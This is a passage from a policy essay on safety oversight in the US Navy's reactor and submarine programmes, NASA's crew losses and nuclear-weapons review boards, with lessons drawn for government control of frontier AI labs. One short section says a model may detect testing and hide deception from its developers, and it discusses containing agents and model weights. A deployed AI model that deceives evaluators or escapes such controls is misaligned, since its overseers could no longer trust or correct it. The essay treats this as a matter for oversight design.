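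Bowman told Congress that he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus and that nobody feared reprisals. His testimony is less reliable on the second point, because an engineer who feared reprisals was unlikely to tell him. But dissent is much harder to lose when it is written down, and the AEC's specialists in emergency cooling had no comparable procedure for recording it.

Naval Reactors also has a small safety section, which analyses possible accidents and checks that the other engineers have not grown used to a danger. It has no special veto. Bowman wanted every engineer to be responsible for safety. He said the engineers worked out which solutions were technically acceptable before considering cost and schedule.

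This arrangement puts promotion and safety under one person, as the AEC did. Milton Shaw, who moved money from safety research to the breeder reactor at the AEC, had learned his methods under Rickover. The Navy may have treated safety differently partly because an unsafe reactor harms it directly. A submarine that loses power is in danger, and foreign governments admit nuclear-powered ships to their ports only because they trust the Navy's safety record. Shaw, by contrast, could ignore doubts about power companies' reactors without endangering the breeder.

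The programme also keeps information mostly from outsiders. Crews and laboratories must report even small departures from normal operation, and headquarters passes the reports on to others who might make the same mistake. An engineer at a shipyard can phone the responsible engineer in Washington directly. The scientists at Los Alamos had accepted a similar bargain.

### USS Thresher and the start of SUBSAFE

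On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard, including 17 civilians. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, said the exact cause was unknown but gave the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed in the engine room, and spray from the leak short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down, which left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the pipes.

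Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. If the rest failed at the same rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard. The shipyard had no rule that required it to stop and investigate further after these results.

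The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it return to the surface if water gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope lets the Navy list every relevant pipe, valve and section of hull and apply strict rules to all of them. It also leaves out serious hazards such as fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker started a fire on USS Miami that did so much damage that the Navy scrapped the submarine.

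A submarine needs a SUBSAFE certificate before it can operate without restrictions. Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed record of a weld or the result of a pressure test, and even a good weld does not count without a record. The Navy keeps this evidence for the life of the submarine, and anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and show that the system meets the requirements again.

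SUBSAFE also gives three separate offices a say in certification. The programme manager is responsible for building or repairing the submarine, and for the cost and schedule of that work. The technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and only its designated experts can approve an exception. A safety office audits the work. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

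Technical authority works because the person who wants the submarine back at sea cannot waive a test. The Navy's technical experts can still grant a bad exception, but they must identify the risk and are accountable for the decision.

Auditors inspect individual submarines and the organizations that work on them, including Navy headquarters. In the mid-1980s, reviews found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat mandatory standards as goals. The Navy had started the reviews without being prompted by another sinking, although the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 added urgency. The Navy caught the decline, which is a good sign, but standards had slipped in only about twenty years.

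The paperwork can also be false. In 2021 the former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud over test results for steel castings used in submarine hulls. The falsification had gone on for about three decades. No submarine is known to have sunk because of it. Auditors who check only the records cannot easily detect an invented result if it is plausible.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

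According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. From then until he testified in 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have prevented the loss. That is the Navy's own judgement, and investigators have never agreed on why Scorpion sank, so it is safest not to count the loss as a failure of SUBSAFE or as proof of what happens without it.

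At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years, but this comparison overstates the effect of SUBSAFE because many of the sixteen losses involved primitive boats from before the Second World War. Between the end of that war and 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines at sea, including Thresher. That rate would still imply six or seven losses over the next forty years. Better designs and training probably explain part of the remaining difference, but the improvement is large enough that SUBSAFE most likely contributed too.

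Military discipline and secrecy alone do not produce a safety record like the US Navy's. The Soviet navy had both, yet it lost the nuclear submarines K-8, K-219 and K-278 in accidents between 1970 and 1989, and a reactor explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten people in 1985. More specific features of how the US Navy worked must have protected its crews.

### What outsiders could check

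The most thorough outside review of Naval Reactors began when a House subcommittee chairman asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to investigate allegations of unsafe conditions at Knolls. GAO had full access to the programme's information, used its own nuclear engineer, and wrote to more than 4,000 people who worked at Knolls, inviting them to report problems outside working hours (GAO 1991).

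The auditors read over 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports from nine land-based reactors and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. They also found no evidence in radiation records going back to 1967 that anyone had exceeded the federal limit, and they concluded that the safety procedures were adequate. In testimony that April, GAO (1991) had contrasted this "positive program" with the many problems it had reported elsewhere in the Energy Department. The naval programme shared the secrecy and self-regulation common across much of that department, so these cannot fully explain the department's failures.

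GAO did find one serious lapse, in which Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls training site over three months in 1986 worked in air that exceeded federal exposure limits. A board from Naval Reactors blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled such work. Knolls then modelled its asbestos rules on its much stricter radiation rules. Naval Reactors had apparently been less disciplined about this non-nuclear hazard than about radiation.

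The auditors also looked for signs that officials had used classification to hide problems. Among thousands of secret documents, they found eleven that seemed not to need classification, and Naval Reactors agreed to declassify six. One secret report recorded that a vending machine had given an employee a mild electric shock. Since several unclassified documents described chemical spills and contamination, GAO concluded that officials were overcautious rather than dishonest. This was much better than the AEC in 1947, but GAO thought the secrecy had still contributed to public mistrust, especially at Knolls.

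GAO's findings do not cover reactors at sea, and its auditors did not choose the secret documents at random. Such external scrutiny also depended on people willing to complain. For example, GAO (1980) had earlier examined 17 allegations from two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut.

The NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards provide more regular scrutiny by reviewing the classified safety analyses of new designs. Naval Reactors has changed equipment in response to the NRC's concerns, but it asks for these reviews voluntarily, and the NRC cannot refuse it a licence. The public can read annual reports such as *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) and *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026). Naval Reactors' own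 staff write both, and the director approves them.

The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, which began in August 2002, is weaker evidence of safety than the GAO review. NASA (2002) covered SUBSAFE, and the 2003 report covered Naval Reactors. The NASA team visited the Navy to find practices worth copying, not to search for violations. A Navy official co-chaired the exchange, and a representative of Naval Reactors approved the factual account of his own organization. The reports are therefore most useful as accounts of how the Navy says its procedures work.

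Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) to SUBSAFE, calling it "An Example of a Successful Safety Program". She had worked in safety engineering for 40 years by the time of *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), so her choice of example carries some weight. But any outside academic who studies SUBSAFE has to rely heavily on what the Navy will disclose.

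### How much would carry over to AI

The Navy's engineers have worked for decades with physics that they understand well. The reactors on its ships largely regulate themselves, because hotter cooling water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, which weakens the chain reaction. Engineers can calculate this effect before they build anything. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI model will deceive its developers. Inspecting a pipe joint also doesn't change how it behaves, whereas a test that finds no deception in a model may only mean that the model detected that it was being tested.

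Naval Reactors also changes its designs slowly. It developed 27 types of plant in its first 55 years and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience, which it used to revise its requirements. A frontier lab can release several models a year and replace them before it has learned much about how they fail.

But the Navy's programmes were not always so settled. Rickover's engineers had the first nuclear submarine at sea by January 1955, less than seven years after they started. The Navy changed the SUBSAFE requirements 37 times in the programme's first eleven years. A new government AI programme could write down dissents, keep good records and give someone other than the project manager the power to refuse an exception before the science is mature.

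A narrow programme like SUBSAFE would fit some AI dangers better than others. Inspectors could check whether agents in a test environment can reach the internet and who can copy the model weights, and they could block a training run until they had that evidence. Such a rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Certifying that a model has no harmful aims would be much harder, because nobody agrees on what evidence would be enough.

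The Navy's system also depends on people staying for a long time, and a government that took over a lab could not give its researchers 25 years of experience by decree. In his testimony, Bowman quoted Rickover's warning that no single element of Naval Reactors would work by itself, because each depended on all the others. If a lab copied only the fixed term for its director, the main effect would be to make the director difficult to remove.

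Naval Reactors also learns from a large civilian industry whose failures are public, an advantage that a classified AI programme could easily destroy. Between January 1988 and August 1990, the Bettis laboratory reviewed 360 NRC documents about problems at commercial plants and found 30 that were relevant to its own reactors. Its sister laboratory, Knolls, has taught thousands of staff about the Challenger accident from published accounts. If the government classified the work of every frontier lab, its safety researchers would have far fewer outside failures to learn from.

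## NASA from Apollo to the present: how an open agency's safety practice decayed

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) has lost three crews. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test in 1967, seven died on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and seven died on the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Congress created NASA in 1958 as a civilian agency, and it has worked largely in public, with televised launches, open budget debates and published technical reports. Classification therefore explains little about these deaths. In all three cases, engineers at NASA or its contractors had noticed the hazard beforehand.

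### The rocket team from Huntsville

NASA got much of its early expertise by taking over a military group. On 1 July 1960 the Army transferred to NASA more than 4,000 people in Huntsville, Alabama, who built rockets under Wernher von Braun. The group's core was about a hundred engineers who had developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. Concentration-camp prisoners assembled the missiles, and the conditions killed thousands of them. NASA had asked for about half of the team in 1958, but the Army refused to split it. The 1960 transfer gave NASA the whole group, with its director, workshops and test stands, and NASA named it the Marshall Space Flight Center.

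The team kept its habits as well as its people. Its engineers built the first copies of a rocket themselves so they could judge a contractor's work. Von Braun expected team members to deal with any problem they noticed in their own field, even on someone else's project. Every week about two dozen managers each sent him a page of notes, and he wrote comments in the margins and circulated the whole set. According to an often repeated story, he sent champagne to an engineer who admitted that his mistake might have caused a missile to fail. All thirteen of the team's Saturn V rockets reached orbit.

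A government takeover of a frontier lab would move a team from civilian to military or intelligence work, the opposite direction from the Huntsville transfer. But that transfer is still good evidence that experts can change owners without losing their way of working, at least if the new owner takes them all and wants what they were already building.

The habits weakened after the Moon programme ended. *Inside NASA* (1993), by the political scientist Howard McCurdy, traces the decline of the agency's engineering culture. NASA began with research laboratories and rocket groups that did their own technical work and expected to learn from failed tests. Apollo was too big for NASA to do that work itself, so most of the money went to companies. NASA's own staff then fell from about 36,000 in the mid-1960s to about 22,000 in the early 1980s. The agency hired few young engineers, and the engineers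 who stayed spent more time supervising contracts. Failures also became harder to admit, because NASA now depended on its reputation to get its budget each year.

McCurdy's account explains a lot, but it can make the early years sound better than they were. The Apollo 1 fire happened when the culture he admired was near its peak.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and it contained a lot of nylon netting and Velcro. A fire started, probably from a spark in damaged wiring. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in good conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it, and they lost consciousness much sooner than that.

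NASA had not classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. It had also flown astronauts in pure oxygen on sixteen earlier flights without a fire. Four months before the accident, an executive at General Electric had warned the manager of the Apollo spacecraft about this danger. The manager ordered a review, but he thought there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting.

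Soviet secrecy may have hidden one further warning from NASA. The cosmonaut trainee Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in March 1961, and the Soviet Union did not publicise the accident until the 1980s. The news probably would not have changed NASA's mind, though, since US military laboratories had already had several oxygen fires.

NASA was also not fully open. In late 1965, NASA's General Samuel Phillips wrote a scathing review of North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. Congress learned about the review only when Senator Walter Mondale asked about it after the fire. NASA also ran the accident investigation itself, but it published the findings, redesigned the hatch and replaced most of the flammable materials.

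Congress responded by setting up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, according to NASA. Its members are outside experts who inspect NASA's work and advise its administrator. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission's safeguards committee, the panel did not have to review each project before work went ahead, and it has never had the power to stop a launch.

### Challenger's O-rings

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of segments that workers stacked at the launch site. At each joint, a pair of rubber O-rings, about 7 millimetres thick and more than 11 metres in circumference, kept the burning gas inside. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open. The rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

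Engineers at Marshall, which managed the boosters, criticised the joint in the late 1970s after tests showed that it opened under pressure. Hot gas damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The next year NASA formally recorded that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, so one failure could destroy the shuttle. But it waived its own requirement for a backup and kept flying. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), engineers found more gas leakage than ever before. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe. Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for every later flight.

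On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning implied that the O-rings would be at about 29 degrees Fahrenheit (−2 °C). In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then muted the line, and one of them told the company's vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, four managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Marshall did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision that Thiokol had objected. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

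The engineers had made a weaker case than their own records allowed. They showed data only from flights with damaged O-rings, and since damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers later looked at all 24 flights, including those without damage. The joints had been at 63 degrees or below on four flights, and all four had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300.

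Richard Feynman, who had inspected the Oak Ridge plant as a young man, served on the commission. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could fly every day for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. Feynman also objected that managers claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the way through an O-ring, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

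The Rogers Commission titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". NASA had safety staff, but they had no part in the decision to launch Challenger, and nobody thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference the night before. At Marshall, the head of safety and quality reported to the director whose engineering he was supposed to check. At headquarters, the few people responsible for safety spent only part of their time on the shuttle.

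### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, gives the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the damaged seals. Vaughan called it the normalization of deviance. The deviance was in the hardware, which did not behave as its designers had predicted, and engineers and managers accepted it by following the rules. People now often use the phrase differently, for employees who get used to breaking rules.

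She found the same sequence repeated for years. A flight came back with a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring. Officials formally acknowledged that the risk had increased, and engineers analysed the evidence. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, recorded this through the proper procedure, and flew again. The next time, they judged the damage against what they had already accepted instead of the original design. Each step was small, and each successful flight seemed to confirm the last decision.

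Vaughan partly blamed production pressure. She also described what she called structural secrecy, in which information can be lost without anyone hiding it. Specialists know only their own part of the work, and each level of management passes up a shorter summary than it received. An unclassified organization can therefore lose a warning in much the same way as a compartmentalized one.

The theory explains the years before the accident better than the night before it. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers said the risk was not normal, and people with more authority overruled them. That looks more like an ordinary failure of management than a shared blind spot. Vaughan answers that the engineers had signed off on earlier damage themselves, so they could not easily explain why this launch was different, and that NASA's culture was to discount any worry without numbers to support it. Her answer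 is plausible, but it risks excusing managers who had a clear warning.

The theory is also much easier to apply after an accident. Nearly every complicated machine has faults that its operators have decided to accept, and most of those decisions turn out fine. Operators can't use Vaughan's sequence to identify which fault will kill someone, but it suggests that they should keep comparing results with the original requirement and ask what evidence would make them stop.

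### Columbia and the foam

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters. But the shuttle had another defect, in the insulating foam on its big external tank, which Marshall also managed. Under the original rules, nothing was supposed to fall off the tank and hit the shuttle, but foam came off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA came to treat repairing the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters, and managers let flights continue before anyone had finished studying the cause.

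On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see whether it had made a hole. They estimated the damage with a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. The model predicted that the foam had penetrated deep into the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated the depth.

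Military cameras and satellites, whose abilities were largely classified, could have photographed the wing. The accident investigation board found that engineers had made three separate requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that someone had asked the Defense Department for help, and she asked other managers who needed the pictures. She did not ask the engineers who had requested them. When nobody claimed a formal requirement, she had the request cancelled. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email warning of "potentially grave hazards" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers.

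Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February, after hot gas entered the wing. Investigators later fired foam at a similar wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across. They judged that if NASA had known about the damage early in the flight, it might have rescued the crew with another shuttle, although the attempt would have been very risky.

The Columbia board concluded that the engineers were having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had been in the same position in 1986. Normally, whoever wants to fly has to prove that it is safe. Reversing the burden does particular harm when evidence is missing. Columbia's engineers couldn't show that the wing had a hole without the images their managers had refused them.

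The safety office NASA created after Challenger did not help much. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia but did not take up the engineers' concerns, and much of their funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check. Schedule pressure had also returned. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

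### The reforms and resignations of 2003

The Columbia board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority like the one in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. NASA did so after some delay, and opened an engineering and safety centre whose specialists could investigate problems for any programme. It also began inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit. These reforms helped, but on the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet again, this time for a year.

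Before the accident, NASA removed five of the advisory panel's nine members, along with two consultants, after the panel warned that the shuttle faced safety trouble without more money. According to Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa* (2003), which summarised a New York Times report, some of those removed saw this as an attempt to suppress their criticism. Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral on the panel, resigned in protest. NASA admitted that it had forced the others out but said it wanted younger members with more current skills.

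On 22 September 2003, all nine members of NASA's safety panel and two consultants resigned. Both the Columbia board and Congress had criticised the panel for its lack of influence, according to FlightGlobal. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reports that one member told the New York Times that resigning was the "honorable thing" to do because it would let NASA's administrator restructure the panel more freely, while others said NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough. Art Zygielbaum, one of those who resigned, also said NASA was doing little to fix safety flaws on the space station, according to a press extract on NASA Watch.

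The panel's members had probably noticed that their presence let NASA claim an independent check that it wasn't really using, and resigning was the strongest thing they could do about it. NASA appointed a new panel that November. Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel* reports that the new members could ask the engineering and safety centre for technical help, which reduced their dependence on the programmes they reviewed. The cover letter of the NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) notes that the panel also sends its annual report to Congress under a 2005 law.

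### Starliner

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and began paying companies to fly its astronauts. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA spent much of the summer deciding whether the crew could safely return in it.

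In February 2025, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate Starliner's crewed flight. The team interviewed 66 people, and NASA released its 312-page report a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the findings in detail. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two earlier flights without a crew, and NASA had accepted the risk without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. In 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch, so there was never a good time to stop for more thorough tests.

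Once again, some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe before Boeing had to show it was safe. One said that opposing the programme was like "pushing a rock uphill". Witnesses also described shouting in meetings and people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

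The report named three root causes. NASA's hands-off contract had left it knowing too little about the capsule, Boeing's systems engineering had been inadequate, and the programme had put its providers' success above technical rigour. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged in the agency's release on the report that its desire to have two companies that could fly astronauts had influenced its engineering decisions.

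Despite all this, NASA made the cautious choice and brought Starliner back without its crew. Another thruster failed on the way down, which left no backup for one direction of control, but the capsule landed safely. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. The people who doubted Starliner had a miserable summer, but the decision went their way, as it had not for the engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia.

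NASA also waited until February 2026 to call the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The threshold is $2 million of damage, and the costs had exceeded it more than a hundredfold. Isaacman blamed the delay on concern for the programme's reputation. He had not led NASA during the flight, so this was easier for him to admit than for his predecessor, but his explanation fits the rest of the report. In its 2025 annual report, quoted by SpaceQ, the advisory panel thought the failure to declare a mishap had left staff at NASA and Boeing confused about who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk.

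### Staff losses and the panel's latest warnings

The panel's 2025 report also concluded that NASA could not carry out Artemis III, then its planned Moon landing, with appropriate safety margins. The mission combined too many things that nobody had done before, including using a new lander that would have to refuel in orbit. NASA announced major changes to the programme two days later. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence, so the panel's influence on the decision is unclear. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel said it would soon recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, the mission now meant to land astronauts.

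The panel also worries about who will be left to do the engineering. People left NASA in 2025 at a rate "not seen in years", after budget cuts led to hiring freezes and paid early retirements. SpaceQ reports that the workforce will fall to roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. Isaacman plans to replace some contractors with government engineers, which he described as regaining "lost muscle memory". That would reverse part of the decline McCurdy described, but NASA has just lost many of the people who could train the new staff.

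The Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which builds scientific spacecraft, lost a third of its employees in 2025. *NASA relocations could hinder agency's ability to build spacecraft* (Eisner, 2026) reports that more than half of the engineers in an internal survey said they intended to leave soon. NASA has also moved staff out of more than 80 facilities there to save on maintenance and reduce waste. NPR's *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (2026) reports that a radio laboratory lost almost all its equipment in a move during a government shutdown, while its engineers were at home. NASA then launched a satellite in July 2026 before those engineers could test whether it could communicate with Earth.

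This evidence comes mainly from seven current and former employees, and NASA did not answer NPR's questions in time for the broadcast. No astronauts were at risk. But if the employees' account is right, a decision about buildings eliminated a test that no one had judged unnecessary.

### Warnings that reached the public

Before each accident, openness did little good because the important warnings were in memos, private emails and a teleconference, and outsiders couldn't ask for documents they didn't know about. No law prevented Boisjoly or Rocha from telling a journalist, but few employees want to risk their careers over a danger they can't prove.

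Public warnings could fail too. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the advisory panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. Columbia was lost less than ten months later. Blomberg was mostly worried about postponed upgrades and the long-term loss of safety margins, so acting on his advice might not have saved the crew. But he had accurately described the general problem to the people who controlled the budget.

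Openness worked much better after the accidents than before them. In February 1986 the New York Times published internal warnings about the O-rings, less than two weeks after Challenger's launch. The next day Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, told a closed session of the Rogers Commission that his company's engineers had opposed the launch. The commission then questioned the participants in public. When Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility, Representative Edward Markey proposed barring the company from NASA contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joint.

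The records also let outsiders correct the first explanations. Vaughan at first expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules, but she changed her mind after reading thousands of pages of NASA documents in the National Archives. If the programme had been classified, the original investigators might have been the only people who could test their own account.

Even NASA now discloses less about some technical failures than about the arguments over them. The Starliner report includes frank quotations about meetings where people shouted at each other, but NASA blacked out many details of the thruster failures and helium leaks, partly at Boeing's request. Engineers at other companies may not learn enough about the thrusters to avoid the same fault.

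## Outside reviewers with security clearances

A government can have outsiders examine a secret programme if it gives them security clearances. The committee that Groves appointed to review Los Alamos worked this way, and so did the congressional auditors who investigated the Knolls laboratory. Clearances would also be the obvious way to keep evaluators like METR involved after a government classified a frontier lab's work.

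Even when outside reviewers have clearances, the value of their review depends on how much they can see, who appoints them, how well they understand the technology, whether they can force the programme to respond, and what they may publish. American nuclear weapons provide the longest record on these five points, because Congress has sent both temporary panels and a permanent board to examine them.

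### The Drell panel and the Sandia engineers

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electrical systems that fire them. In the early 1970s some of its engineers began to worry about fires. Stan Spray, who tested weapon parts under extreme conditions, found that a scorched circuit board could carry current where it was supposed to insulate. In a burning bomber, electricity might therefore reach a bomb's detonators by an unintended path. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes the work of Spray and his superior Robert Peurifoy, who spent much of his career trying to get older weapons fixed.

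By 1972 Sandia had a remedy that put two "strong links" and one "weak link" in an isolated region of the weapon. The strong links are switches that normally stay open. One closes only when it receives a coded signal from an operator, and the other only when it senses motion that matches the weapon's planned flight. The weak link breaks if it gets too hot, so a fire disables the weapon instead of arming it.

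In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, sent the government a classified letter urging it to modify or retire many of the nuclear weapons that aircraft carried. The first bomb with the new safety system entered service in 1977, but work on the older weapons did not start until 1984. New weapons had priority in the budget, and the military expected them to replace the old ones. Sandia's engineers had good evidence and the clearances to present it, but almost everyone they could lawfully tell worked for the same programme.

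Two government panels criticised the delay, one in 1985 and the other in 1988. In the spring of 1990, the public learned that the weapons laboratories wanted the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, removed from bombers on alert and urgent changes made to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the laboratories' directors undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

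The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. The committee published their findings that December as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), keeping the discussion of individual weapons in a separate classified section.

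Drell's panel compared the weapons with numerical limits from 1968. In a fire, crash or other accident, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation was supposed to be no more than one in a million. No such limit covered accidents that only scattered plutonium, which are much more likely. The panel praised the military's record, since no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. But it found that the government had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade, which confirmed what Sandia's engineers had been saying.

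The panel also questioned the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. Its designers had chosen a conventional explosive that can go off in a violent accident. The safer alternative has about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be bigger and heavier. The warheads also sit close to a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate too. The panel asked for a national review of whether such missiles were acceptable, but did not demand a redesign.

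To stop problems from lingering again, the panel wanted "red teams" of experts to look for flaws in each weapon. The teams would include no one from the weapon's design team and could take unresolved disputes as far as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The existing review groups usually had a chairman from the military service that would use the weapon, which the panel saw as a conflict of interest. The panel also wanted anyone who claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof. NASA's engineers lacked that protection before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

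The panel's results were mixed. Before it reported, the government had already removed the SRAM-A from alert bombers and begun modifying the artillery shells, so the laboratories deserve more of the credit for those steps. The Defense and Energy Departments later set up a joint advisory committee on weapon safety, as the panel had proposed. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and ordered the nuclear artillery shells withdrawn, mainly because the Cold War was ending. Later in the decade, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded that retirements had resolved most of the panel's concerns. But the Navy kept the W88, and the government replaced its aging conventional explosive with more of the same kind.

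The Drell panel did well on the five points. It had broad access, and Congress chose its members, who understood the physics. It could publish its main conclusions and explain the hazards in terms an outsider could follow. It had no power to compel a response, although it reported to a committee that helped write the defence budget. Its main weakness was that it was temporary, so it couldn't check a few years later what had happened to its recommendations.

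### How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board works

Congress had created a permanent reviewer two years earlier for the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department makes and handles nuclear weapons. House investigators had found the main production plants "riddled with safety problems", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. Representative Ron Wyden blamed a conflict between safety and the Reagan administration's production targets. In the Energy Department's own briefing, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Sosson (2026) acknowledges that Congress acted because of growing concern about protecting workers and the public.

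The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is supposed to have five members. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and they must be civilians, US citizens and respected experts in nuclear safety. According to DNFSB, no more than three may belong to the same political party. The Board has its own technical staff, and workers at the sites can report safety concerns to it directly.

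The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which it sends to the Energy Secretary and publishes. The Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. If he accepts, his department must produce a plan for carrying it out. If he rejects it, the Board can repeat the recommendation, but the Secretary makes the final decision and has to explain it to Congress. Like the reactor safeguards committee after 1957, the Board can make it embarrassing to ignore expert advice but cannot itself stop an operation.

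This division of power is reasonable because the Energy Secretary remains responsible for the sites and cannot blame an accident on a board that approved the work. A board without a veto may also find it easier to raise a doubt early, before it has enough evidence to justify a shutdown. The disadvantage is delay. In 2012 the Board recommended cleaning up a contaminated building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, because a fire there could expose more than 1,000 workers to dangerous radiation. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that the problem was still not resolved to the Board's satisfaction six years later.

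The Board can also keep asking about a danger after the Energy Department has rejected its advice. The department turned down a 2019 recommendation on Savannah River's tritium facilities, where a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could harm workers nearby. In 2023 the Board, which has a separate power to require reports, demanded one each year on safety improvements there. The Drell panel could not follow up in this way.

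### The fight over the Board's access

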